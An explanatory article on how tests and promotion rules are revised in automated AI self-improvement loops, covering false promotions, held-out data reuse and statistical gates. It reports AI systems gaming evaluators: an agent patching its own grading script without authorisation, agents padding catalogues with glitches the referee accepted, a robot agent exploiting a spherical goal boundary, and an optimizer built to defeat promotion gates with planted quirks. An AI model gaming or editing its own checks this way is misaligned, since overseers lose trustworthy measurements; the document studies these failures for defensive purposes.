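# How to revise the tests that govern automated AI improvement

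## How tests steer an automated improvement loop

An automated improvement loop repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores the changed versions and keeps some of them. The changes may be to a model's weights, its prompts or its harness, the ordinary code around a model that manages its tools, memory and search. When the system being improved also proposes the changes, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Most of the literature is very recent. In October 2026, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for that phrase and its close variants and found 173 records, 153 of them from the same year (*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, 2026).

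A loop that runs for days without human involvement uses test scores to choose which changes to keep. Over a long run, the tests become less useful or turn out to have been wrong from the start, and then they have to change. But making a test easier also raises scores, without improving the system. The difficulty is allowing necessary changes to the tests without letting the system use them to look better than it is.

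### The working parts

The *optimizer* is the part of the loop that proposes changes. It is usually a language model agent, a model that works through a task in steps, running code and reading the results. The *evaluator* turns a candidate's output into a score. It can be a set of unit tests, a written rubric, a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) or another language model acting as judge. The *development signal* is the set of scores that the loop uses to propose, rank or accept changes. The *promotion rule* determines whether a candidate replaces the current system.

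A *held-out set* contains test tasks whose contents the optimizer never sees. An *audit* is a measurement of the system that is not used to choose which changes to keep. Hiding a task's contents stops the optimizer from writing the answers into its code, but the loop can still use scores on the hidden tasks to choose the winning version. If it does, part of that version's lead is luck, and the scores no longer count as an audit.

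### One run: AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes AIDE², a loop built at the company Weco AI that has one agent inside another. The inner agent receives existing code and a metric, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. It sees a public score while it works. At the end it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data that the inner agent never sees. The tasks come from three families: training machine learning models, writing heuristics for combinatorial puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

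An agent's grade is the plain average of its private scores. With *T* tasks,

g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r_t(x_t),

where x_t is the solution that agent *a* hands in on task *t* and r_t is the private score on that task. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent together with their grades, and rewrites the inner agent's code. So the outer agent is the optimizer, the grade is its development signal, and the private data form a held-out set which the loop does use for selection. The promotion rule is as simple as such a rule can be: the version with the highest grade so far becomes the one that the next step edits. Srikanth and colleagues fixed this rule for the whole run.

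Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years received a grade of 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that used only that score, without the private data, would have preferred them.

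An audit confirms the overall rise from 0.703 to 0.778 more firmly than it confirms each of the seven steps. The steps average about 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues treat gaps of 0.004 to 0.007 as within noise, so one or more of the steps could be a *false promotion*, a promotion of a candidate no better than the system it replaces. They acknowledge that a falsely accepted rewrite becomes the base for everything after it. For the audit, they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had never influenced selection, and the final agent beat the starting agent on all of them. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the mean percentile rose from 0.678 to 0.722. The agent from step 47 did slightly better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, by margins within the error bars.

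The final agent also included a change to one of its own tests. A hidden scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and one of the rewrites added a small patch that stopped the crashes. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair and note that the loop could have exploited the fault instead. Chen and colleagues, reviewing the same experiment, list it as a case of a compromised audit.

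### A promotion rule that said no

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent, published in October 2026, whose promotion rule has several conditions, unlike a rule that only takes the highest grade. The agent can edit its own prompts, tools, skills and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier runs. A separate program, the kernel, holds the scorers, the hidden data and the promotion rule, and the agent cannot write to the kernel.

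To pass the gate, an edit may change at most twelve files, and none of the kernel's. The kernel then runs the edited agent on three tasks from the development signal (parsing a data format, planning a short route, colouring a graph) and on two held-out tasks, which also count towards the decision. Neither group's average score may fall by more than 0.03, an allowance for noise. The edited agent may cost at most 1.5 times as much as the current version. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel treats the jump as an anomaly and holds the edit until a person has looked at it.

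The system has submitted one edit of its own to this gate so far. After sixteen runs on research problems, it wrote four lessons for its playbook, including one to try a restricted search for about a minute before committing a large budget to it. The system scored 0.944 on the development tasks with these lessons and 0.927 without them. It also spent $5.50 with them, 2.02 times the current version's $2.72, and the gate rejected the edit.

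Both versions scored a perfect 1.000 on the two held-out tasks. Those tasks could still have exposed a candidate that had become worse, but they could no longer distinguish between two competent versions. The development tasks were hardly more informative, because the gain of 0.017 is smaller than the gate's allowance for noise and the kernel ran each task with a single random seed. With the scores this close, the decision depended only on the cost limit. Ganesan says a human should decide, as a question of policy, whether such a small gain is worth twice the money. That seems right, since the measurements do not establish 1.5 as the correct limit.

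### What a revision can change

A *test revision* can change the criteria, the data or the promotion rule, and the Infinity Machine gives an example of each.

The criteria determine what the evaluator counts as good. In one project, agents searched brightness records from TESS, a space telescope that looks for planets passing in front of their stars, and an automatic referee scored each catalogue of claimed finds. The agents soon filled their catalogues with instrument glitches, which the referee scored as genuine events. After Ganesan tightened the referee with physical limits, the score for the same, unchanged catalogue fell from 94.5 points to 30.5.

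The data are the tasks and the reference examples. In another project, an agent set up a search for a large error-correcting code, a set of 16-bit words that can still be told apart after any two bits are lost. It entered 215 words as the best known result. A second agent, assigned to look for flaws in the task before the search began, found a code of 223 words on a public leaderboard. The first agent then replaced the record and the starting example, and added more known cases for checking the scoring program. With the old record in place, the loop could have counted an already published code as a discovery.

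If Ganesan raised the promotion rule's cost limit from 1.5 to 2.1, the candidate with the four lessons would be promoted, even though every task and score stayed the same.

### Why both courses are risky

Each promoted version is the starting point for the next, so an error in a test can affect later versions without being noticed. In one Infinity Machine run, an agent wrote a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any set of inputs in order. For 31 inputs, the record is 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent reversed the ends of the scoring range, so the installed test gave 1.0 to a network with 186 comparisons and 0.455 to the record. It would have given 0.364 to a record-breaking network with 179.

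None of the safeguards caught this. The kernel had checked the scoring program against known cases, and an auditing agent had built 23 files designed to fool it, but those checks covered only which networks the program accepts, not how it ranks them. The search found nothing better than 180. If it had, the loop would have treated the better network as worse, and the final report, which takes the solution with the highest score, would have left it out. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics loop in which a similar fault did affect the outcome. Over 123 rounds, changes kept passing their tests while the robot never completed its target task. The loop's evaluator used a spherical boundary around the goal, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface.

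That is a strong reason to correct tests, but correcting a test also changes the scores. The TESS catalogue lost 64 points because the referee changed, and a looser referee could have added points just as easily. Chen and colleagues call the general problem criterion drift. When a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on one scale. The curve can then rise because of the changed criterion alone, and someone who sees only the curve can't tell whether that happened.

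### What makes a revision legitimate

A revision to a test is legitimate if someone authorised makes it, under a rule set beforehand, for reasons that do not depend on whose score rises, and in a form that others can check later. This is a workable way to separate correction from *gaming*, which is raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The definition depends on how the change was made rather than on whether scores go up or down, because an honest correction may do either.

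The patch in AIDE² was probably a correct repair, but it was not a legitimate revision. The reason for it was sound, since a script that fails every case when one fails measures the wrong thing, and the agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". However, nobody had authorised the loop to change its own grading, and no rule covered such a change. The patched version was also a candidate for promotion, and it presumably avoided failures that had counted against its predecessors.

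Ganesan's changes to the TESS referee do better. As the system's operator, Ganesan plainly had the authority to make them, and the reason given, that "glitches are not planets", holds regardless of who benefits. Ganesan also published the scores from before and after the first rewrite. But Ganesan did not set a rule for the changes beforehand, and made each of the four rewrites in response to something that had just come to light.

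The corrected record in the code-finding task followed a procedure fixed in advance. The kernel re-ran the known cases, a fresh audit followed, and the log records the grounds for approval and lists the approver as "kernel (autonomous mode)". People disagree about whether a program can be an authorised party. Some would freeze the tests during a run, so that nobody has the authority to revise them until it ends. Others would let the loop revise its evaluators under checks, and still others would reserve every revision for people who follow a written procedure. Another proposal would make the most important rules the hardest to change.

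A legitimate change can still be wrong. The same procedure approved both the corrected record and the reversed sorting score. But legitimacy does provide a trail, so someone who later finds the mistake can see what happened and undo it. Chen and colleagues recommend that every change to an evaluator, rubric or test suite come with a note of what changed, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a *fixed reference*, meaning labelled examples or objective checks that the loop cannot alter.

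### What loops do at present

The same census provides the best available count. Of its 173 records, 114 report results from a loop that actually ran, and 90 of those describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of these 90 studies, 54 (60%) evaluate on tasks that the loop never used for selection. Another 14 also use their evaluation tasks for selection, for instance to choose which saved version to report. Five use held-out tasks for only part of the headline result, 8 don't state whether the tasks were separate, and 9 report no evaluation beyond the development tasks. Seventeen of the 90 (19%) use a promotion rule that allows for noise, under a generous definition that counts scoring a candidate several times before accepting it as enough.

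In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 report no fixed reference to govern the changes.

The percentages probably make the field look better than it is, because of how the papers were coded. A language-model assistant read each paper and proposed every code, citing the supporting passage. A human then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's codes. The two sets of codes differed 177 times, and a third reader, who didn't know which code came from whom, chose the human's 174 times. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the affected items, but no human checked the individual codes for most studies outside the sample.

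Of the 29 studies in the sample itself that remained eligible, only 41% evaluate on tasks that weren't used for selection (95% interval 26% to 59%), and four, or 14%, have a promotion rule that allows for noise. The uncertainty is wide with so few studies, but both figures are lower than those for the full set of 90. Among the 22 studies that call themselves recursive self-improvement, 45% evaluate on tasks that weren't used for selection.

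The count of systems that change their own evaluators is less reliable. The human and the assistant agreed on that item in 73% of cases, a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published estimates from the human-coded sample do not cover it. The 14 and the 8 are therefore better read as a sign that the practice exists than as a measure of how common it is. The coders also counted a control as absent if the paper did not mention it, so some of the eight may have had a fixed reference that their papers did not describe.

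## The case for keeping the tests fixed during a run

Few of the studies in that census report a promotion rule that allows for noise. Without one, a loop will usually promote some changes that improve nothing, even if its tests are sound. People who would freeze the tests during a run start from this problem. They argue that a sound test becomes unreliable mainly through use. Each score the optimizer receives contains a little information about the particular tasks in the test, and over hundreds of rounds the system comes to fit those tasks. Rewriting the criteria mid-run doesn't prevent this, and it adds another way to raise scores. They would rather limit the information the optimizer gets and leave the test unchanged until the run is over.

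### A loop with nothing to find

Chen and colleagues work out what happens when a simple loop tests proposals that are no better than the system it started from. The loop scores the starting system and then N proposals, and promotes each proposal that beats the best score so far. The scores differ only by independent random errors, so every ordering of them is equally likely. The first proposal therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the second 1 in 3, and the 99th 1 in 100. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of false promotions, which is 2.9 after 25 proposals, 4.2 after 99 and 6.5 after 1,000.

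When a loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, the reported score rises even if no proposal makes a real improvement. If the test's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain after 99 proposals is 2.51σ, or about five points when σ is two points. This false gain grows slowly as the loop scores more candidates. An audit would on average find no gain.

AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites. Luck alone would produce 4.2 on average, so the number of promotions is weak evidence that they were real improvements. Their timing is better evidence, because new records soon become rare when they depend on luck, and only about 1.3 promotions would be expected at step 28 or later. AIDE² had five in that period, and its audit also suggests that the improvements were real.

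The null model is a reference point, and real loops can do better or worse. Candidates that face the same tasks share much of their luck, and if they shared all of it, the loop would promote nothing. But if the loop rescores the current system each round, a proposal no longer has to beat an old lucky score, and half of all worthless proposals will win. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language-model agents that revised their own prompts, using 40 reused questions in a setting with no large improvement to find. A rule that kept every edit with a higher score made between 13 and 21 promotions per run. On 120 fresh questions, 72% to 100% of those promotions were no improvement, and the most fragile agent had lost 4.9 points.

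### Older tools for reusing a test

Unlike the null model, a real optimizer bases new proposals on earlier scores, so later candidates depend on the test tasks. Standard statistical tests assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidate. Correcting for the number of tests does not restore that assumption, because the candidates themselves now reflect chance features of the test tasks.

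Statisticians had a remedy long before there were improvement loops. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that lets an analyst reach the held-out data only through a program. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and the program checks it against the held-out data. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, which is a single bit. If they don't, the program returns the held-out result with carefully chosen noise added. The analyst can check a number of results exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that the number that overfit is at most quadratic in that size.

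The same paper contains a simpler argument, which later work on loops also uses. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out data fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, allow 1,024 histories. For each fixed history, the next analysis has the ordinary chance of error, so the total chance of error is at most 2^k times that. An analyst who makes each test strict enough to offset this factor can keep using the same data.

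*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies this to machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard. Its method shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Because scores run from 0 to 1, a team can make only a limited number of improvements that large, which keeps the number of possible score histories small. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions. From 100 to 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error grows by about a quarter, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows tenfold. The error on real leaderboards has often been smaller than in these worst cases.

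### How REUSE rations information

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting of histories to improvement loops. Its procedure, REUSE, uses one held-out set for selection throughout the run. In each round the optimizer proposes K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the current system on the held-out tasks. REUSE then reports which candidate it promoted, if any, but gives the optimizer no scores or list of failed tasks.

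REUSE assumes that the held-out set is a random sample of the tasks that matter, independent of the starting system, the development data and the optimizer's randomness. It also assumes that the held-out set influences the optimizer only through the promotion decisions. The optimizer can otherwise use any model and any development data.

These assumptions make the possible histories countable. One history, for example, is no promotion in the first three rounds and then the promotion of candidate 2 in the fourth. Given that history, the optimizer's next proposals don't depend on the held-out tasks, so a test of those proposals is valid. Nobody knows beforehand which history will occur, but REUSE can make its tests strict enough to be valid for all of them at once.

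When tasks are pass or fail, REUSE uses the paired sign test, which looks only at tasks where the candidate and the current system disagree. The candidate wins a disagreement if it passed and the current system failed. If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each one. The p-value is therefore the probability of getting at least as many heads as the candidate had wins when tossing a fair coin once per disagreement. If several candidates pass the test, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

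How small the p-value has to be depends on an error budget. Each comparison gets

δ = α · w · v / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1)).

Here α is the user's chosen probability that the run contains even one false promotion, t is the round number, and p is the number of promotions so far. C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to pick which p of the earlier t−1 rounds ended in a promotion. The factor K^(p+1) accounts for the K possible winners in each of those p rounds and the K candidates now on trial. The weights w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divide α among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. Each set of weights adds up to at most 1, so the budgets of all possible comparisons add up to at most α.

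The main experiments use only half of δ for the sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. With α = 0.05 and K = 4, the requirements are as follows.

| Stage of the run | δ | Limit for the sign test | Wins needed in 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0031 | 0.0016 | 66 |
| Round 10, no promotions yet | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 71 |
| Round 10, after two promotions | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 78 |

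A single test at the usual 5% level would need 59 wins. Nine rounds of waiting add five wins to the first-round requirement, and two promotions add seven more. Promotions raise the requirement so much because each one gives the optimizer information about which of its proposed changes happened to do well on the held-out tasks.

Some such increase in the threshold seems unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct an optimizer that defeats a more lenient gate even though it receives only promotion decisions. It attaches a quirk with no real effect to each small, genuine improvement. If the candidate is promoted, that shows the held-out tasks happen to favour the quirk. After enough promotions, the optimizer combines the favoured quirks in one last candidate, which passes the test despite being no better than the current system. This attack works against a broad class of gates with a threshold,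 unless the threshold rises with promotions about as fast as REUSE's does. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not cover every pass-or-fail rule.

Rising thresholds also make small improvements harder to detect. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n), where n is the number of held-out tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree. If they disagree on a tenth of 2,000 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is about 2.5 percentage points in round 1 and 4.3 points in round 10 after two promotions. With 10,000 tasks, it is about 1.1 and 1.9 points.

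### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning pipeline. They ran each promotion rule 30 times with a held-out set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They then audited the promotions on another 50,000 examples that no rule had used, and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on those examples.

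"Best of K" promotes whichever candidate has the largest positive gain on the held-out set. The "PACE-style" rule tests every candidate at the 5% level. The "Bonferroni-style" rule divides the 5% evenly among all 1,600 possible tests in a run. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the starting system.

| Promotion rule | Gain (2,000) | False promotions (2,000) | Gain (10,000) | False promotions (10,000) |
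|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of K | 7.04 | 75 of 390 | 7.19 | 71 of 426 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 of 193 | 7.23 | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 of 38 | 6.90 | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of 97 | 7.19 | 0 of 177 |

REUSE made no false promotions and the greedy rule made 146, but their final systems were equally good. The worst false promotion lost 0.89 points, which later rounds made up. So the experiment supports using REUSE to make each promotion trustworthy, but gives little reason to expect a better final system from it. That could change where a bad promotion does lasting damage.

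REUSE's results of zero false promotions need careful interpretation because REUSE, unlike the other rules, screened candidates before testing them on the held-out set. Candidates first had to show a clear gain on 20,000 development examples, and in ten follow-up runs only about four per run reached the held-out test. When Sun and colleagues dropped the screen and tested one candidate in every round, REUSE again made no false promotions, but it averaged only one promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000.

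The held-out test catches worthless candidates that the screen misses. When the screen was deliberately weak, nine worthless candidates reached the held-out test over ten runs, and it rejected them all. A version that promoted everything the weak screen let through made six false promotions. The experiment can't show that counting histories was necessary, because the Bonferroni-style rule ignores histories and also made no false promotions, so the case for that part of REUSE rests on the proof.

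REUSE also gives a lower bound on total progress from the held-out set alone. With 2,000 examples, adding up the bounds for the separate promotions certified 0.92 points on average, against an actual gain of 7.02. A direct comparison between the first and final systems raised the certified gain to 3.10 points, because it needs only one margin for error.

### Other gates and what they promise

PACE, the method that ZayxShawn proposes, treats each candidate as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on the candidate each time the candidate's result differs from the current system's. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE promotes the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, which happens after eight straight wins from the start. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%,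 no matter when PACE stops, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. In trials with one real improvement hidden among useless edits, 30% to 42% of the greedy rule's promotions were false. PACE promoted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

The 5% limit on false promotions applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 200 worthless candidates could expect up to ten. The proof also does not cover candidates that the optimizer built from earlier results on the same questions. ZayxShawn acknowledges both points and treats the second as an empirical question. The PACE-style rule made seven false promotions in 60 Covertype runs, which is reassuring here.

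*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the risk for the whole run, as REUSE does, but requires a fresh sample of evidence for every attempt. Its method, SGM, can allow attempt k a risk of α/(k(k+1)) and doesn't need to count histories. In one demonstration on image classification, the first candidate gained 11.9 points on the confirmation sample and replaced the current model. The second had looked slightly better in development, but it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so SGM rejected it.

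Stricter tests miss more real improvements. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a test at the 5% level detected a modest real gain 28.7% of the time. At the stricter level their error budget allowed for a tenth attempt, the test detected it only 4.6% of the time. In another of their experiments, SGM made no false promotions in 2,000 runs, while a quick screen alone made at least one in 76.5% of runs. But a plain 5% test for each candidate also made no false promotions, and it needed fewer comparisons than SGM.

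Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, think that bounding the chance of even one false promotion is too strict. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad promotions among all promotions, so it can tolerate more bad promotions as the number of good ones grows. They compared the gates on three benchmarks with two models. On average, 45.6% of the greedy rule's promotions were not improvements, compared with 2.8% of TRUST's, and TRUST ended with a larger gain than PACE in all six settings. Two versions of SGM accepted a total of three changes across all their runs.

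TRUST has performed much better than its proof guarantees. With the settings in these experiments, the proof allows up to 30% of promotions, in expectation, to lose ten points or more. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reused tasks. The user has to choose the size of that correction, and Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate it from data. Limiting the share of bad promotions is a sensible tradeoff when the operator can easily undo them. If one bad promotion could do lasting harm, the operator needs a bound that covers the whole run and has to accept slower progress.

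### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Limiting the information an optimizer receives doesn't help if the optimizer can edit the test. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, access to confirmation data, the statistical test and the record of budget used in a protected layer that no candidate can change. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, built a boundary of this kind around a simulated robot arm.

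A language model with fixed weights controls the arm, and the optimizer may rewrite only certain rules and facts in the text that the model reads. It cannot change the division of the tasks, the promotion rule with its safety condition, the limit on model requests or the models themselves. The procedure runs the old and new texts three times each on validation tasks, and promotes the new text if it passes at least three more episodes than the old one and is no less safe. The audit uses two further sets of tasks, which the procedure cannot read, train on or modify. In five runs, the texts that the procedure kept passed 18 to 42 more of the 99 audit episodes than the starting text did.

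Yang and Xu revised their procedure twice, both times between runs, and counted the changes as their own design work. They also let the system rewrite the instructions it uses for improving itself, and fixed a safety criterion before testing the result. The arm touched the table in two audit episodes under the new instructions and in none under the old ones, so the rewrite failed. If they had been free to adjust the criterion at that point, they could easily have decided that two contacts in a simulator were acceptable.

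A protected test can still miss failures. All seven table contacts in the audits came from improved texts, which had met the safety condition on the validation tasks. The robot's tools report the position of the finger's tip, but in every case a part of the finger 12 mm below that tip touched the table. The agent could not observe that part, and Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm should enforce the clearance.

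### What a new held-out set does to the guarantee

Even a rationed test wears out, because the number of wins REUSE requires keeps rising. Similarly, Wu and colleagues prove that if a gate divides a fixed error budget over an endless series of attempts, and the strength of the evidence in each attempt is capped, the expected total number of promotions is finite. A long enough run will therefore need new tasks. Sun and colleagues leave refreshed test sets to future work, but their two assumptions are enough to work out what replacing the test set would do.

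Suppose that after round 10 the operator retires the old set and takes a new random sample from the same population of tasks. The current system can then count as the starting system of a new run. The new sample is independent of that system and of every earlier decision, so both assumptions hold again. The old histories no longer count, so t returns to 1 and p to 0. The operator could also give the old tasks to the optimizer as development data, because they contain no information about which tasks are in the new sample.

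Changing the tests does not reset the error probability α. To keep the chance of any false promotion in the whole run below 5%, the operator has to divide that 5% among the *epochs*, the stretches of the run with unchanged tests. With two epochs at 2.5% each, a candidate in the first round after the change needs 67 wins in 100 disagreements, whereas it would have needed at least 78 with the old set. If every epoch got a new 5%, the chance of at least one false promotion could be as high as 40% after ten epochs. Wu and colleagues also warn that restarting α forfeits the original guarantee. An operator who can't predict the number of replacements could give epoch e a share of α/(e(e+1)), since these shares never add up to more than α.

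ZayxShawn points out that fresh data in every round would also restore validity, but that an agent rarely has a stream of new labelled tasks. Replacing the set once in a while takes far fewer, though they must still be a random sample. An operator whose current system passes nearly everything therefore can't build the new set from the tasks it fails. If the system's results are repeatable, it will fail every task in that set again, and a worthless candidate that happens to pass a few will win on every task where their results differ.

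The operator could instead take a random sample from a new and harder population of tasks, without looking at what the current system can do. The independence assumption then holds, but "better" now means better on the new population. REUSE's earlier certificates still hold only for the old population, so it makes no sense to add the old gains to the new ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by deducting the shift in the task distribution from the old gains. It measures the shift as the largest change in the probability of any group of tasks. The operator would need to know the size of the shift, and a shift of 1% could already cancel the 0.92 points that REUSE certified in the smaller Covertype runs.

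Correcting the evaluator while keeping the same held-out tasks is a worse option. The old certificates concern a different score, as they would after a change of population. Earlier decisions have also given the optimizer information about these tasks, so the count of histories must continue from where it was. If the operator found the fault by reading results on the held-out tasks, the correction depends on those tasks, and REUSE's proof no longer applies.

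### A guarantee about the score

All these methods protect a score against luck and overuse, but they can't show that the score measures the right thing. A stricter gate would not have helped with the Infinity Machine's reversed sorting score, because a worse network would have passed with a real and repeatable gain in the score.

A separate audit may not reveal this sort of error either. Chen and colleagues consider a judge with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers, and an audit grader that shares some fraction λ of it. If the optimizer raises scores by making answers longer, a fraction λ of that false gain also appears in the audit, however many new tasks the audit uses. Choosing a grader from another model family may not remove the bias. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judges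 from other families accepted them too. Only a grader whose errors have a different source, such as a program that checks the answer directly, can show how large the shared bias is.

On this view, an operator who finds such a fault mid-run should stop, correct the test and start a new run. For an eight-day run like AIDE²'s, the lost time is tolerable. A loop meant to run indefinitely has no natural end at which to make corrections, so its operator has to interrupt it for every fault or let it keep promoting changes by a measure known to be wrong.

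## The case for letting the loop improve its own evaluators

Stopping a run to correct a test works only if someone notices the fault, and a loop that runs indefinitely may need new tests faster than people can write them. An alternative is to let the loop revise its evaluators along with everything else. Supporters of this approach still keep part of the evaluation fixed, usually a set of labelled examples.

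### What a frozen evaluator cannot provide

A test stops being useful once the system always passes it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, ran a loop in which one agent learned to write machine learning papers and a second, fixed agent reviewed them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. A better writer could no longer score higher than a worse one, so the loop couldn't choose between them. A stricter promotion rule doesn't solve this. REUSE, for example, counts the tasks on which two systems get different results, and here there would be none.

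In an essay about the project, Iacob and colleagues describe the test as a ceiling on how far the agent can improve. People can raise it by writing harder benchmarks, but these are expensive.

For many tasks there is no test to freeze. No program can mark a research paper, a proof in ordinary prose or a hospital discharge summary. But people have often judged such work before. Conferences have accepted and rejected papers, and mathematicians have graded Olympiad proofs. Those decisions don't cover newly written papers, but a loop can use them to check whether an automatic reviewer agrees with human ones, and to improve it. The loop can then use the reviewer to improve the system that writes the papers.

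### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

Iacob and colleagues published their system in June 2026 and later revised it. Its name combines two older ideas. The Red Queen hypothesis, proposed by the biologist Leigh Van Valen in 1973, says that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite helps. The new system relies on tests instead of proofs.

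The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code for one or more task agents, their evaluators, and a meta-agent, which acts as the optimizer by editing the workspace. At every step, the system either makes an edited copy of a workspace or runs one evaluation on an existing one.

The system divides the run into epochs. Within an epoch, it freezes one evaluator for each kind of work that needs one, so the same reviewer marks every writer's papers. Meanwhile, the meta-agents' edits also produce new reviewers. The system tests these candidates on a fixed reference, which for paper reviewing is a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions.

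At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the frozen reviewer only if it scores higher on the reference. The score is a deliberately low estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. It is the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, where S and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions. A reviewer with 40 correct decisions out of 50 scores 0.69, while one with 4 out of 5 scores only 0.42, although both were right 80% of the time.

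After replacing a reviewer, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It can find these scores because each record lists the evaluators that affected it. The papers stay in the archive, as do results that did not involve the reviewer, such as whether a program passed its unit tests. The new reviewer scores the saved papers when the search returns to their workspace, not all at once, and the writer doesn't have to write them again.

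The operator sets the rule for all of this before the run, and the writers' scores don't directly affect the decision. Generous scoring doesn't help a reviewer get selected unless it also improves the reviewer's agreement with the human decisions.

### Two bounds

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the fixed reference. The system usually has only an estimate of it, from the examples that e has marked so far. If every estimate is within η of the exact score, then

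Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new evaluator replaces the old one only if its estimate is higher. Its exact score can be at most η below its estimate, and the old evaluator's exact score can be at most η above its own. If η is 0.03 and the old evaluator's exact score is 0.80, the new one's can't be lower than 0.74. If every candidate marks the whole reference and the system compares the exact scores, η is zero and each replacement is a strict improvement. The cautious estimate is far too low for candidates with few results, so η becomes small only after each candidate has marked many examples.

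The bound applies only to the examples in the reference. As the system compares more challengers on the same examples, some will score well by chance, just as worthless candidates do when a loop keeps the highest scorer. A replacement can then improve Q without improving the evaluator's judgment of new papers. The bound also does not show whether agreement with a fixed reference is the right standard.

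The other bound limits the cost of re-scoring. If the system could replace an evaluator after every step, it might have to redo all its earlier scoring each time. It therefore allows replacements only at checkpoints, each ρ times as far into the run as the previous one. With a total budget of B evaluations, all the re-scoring together covers at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

records. Most of the main experiments used ρ = 2 and B = 12,288, which gives a maximum of 24,576. Re-scoring everything after each evaluation would take about 75 million. The schedule saves this work by correcting faults more slowly. If an evaluator starts to fail just after evaluation 4,096, the next chance to replace it comes at 8,192, after a third of the whole budget.

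### How much the evolving evaluators helped

The baseline in the main experiments is a similar search with frozen evaluators. The margins below are 95% intervals for paper writing and standard errors for proofs.

| Task | Frozen evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 held-out tasks |
| Programming, Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 held-out tasks |
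| Paper writing, similar search cost | 21.8% ± 4.0 | 38.8% ± 4.8 | 100 papers per writer, four AI reviewers |
| Proof writing, best prover found | 3.73 ± 0.43 of 7 | 4.33 ± 0.41 of 7 | 20 problems, three AI graders |

The result on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to 23 and 21 solved tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Iacob and colleagues give no error bars. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of replacing an evaluator, because the evolving run added a code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests.

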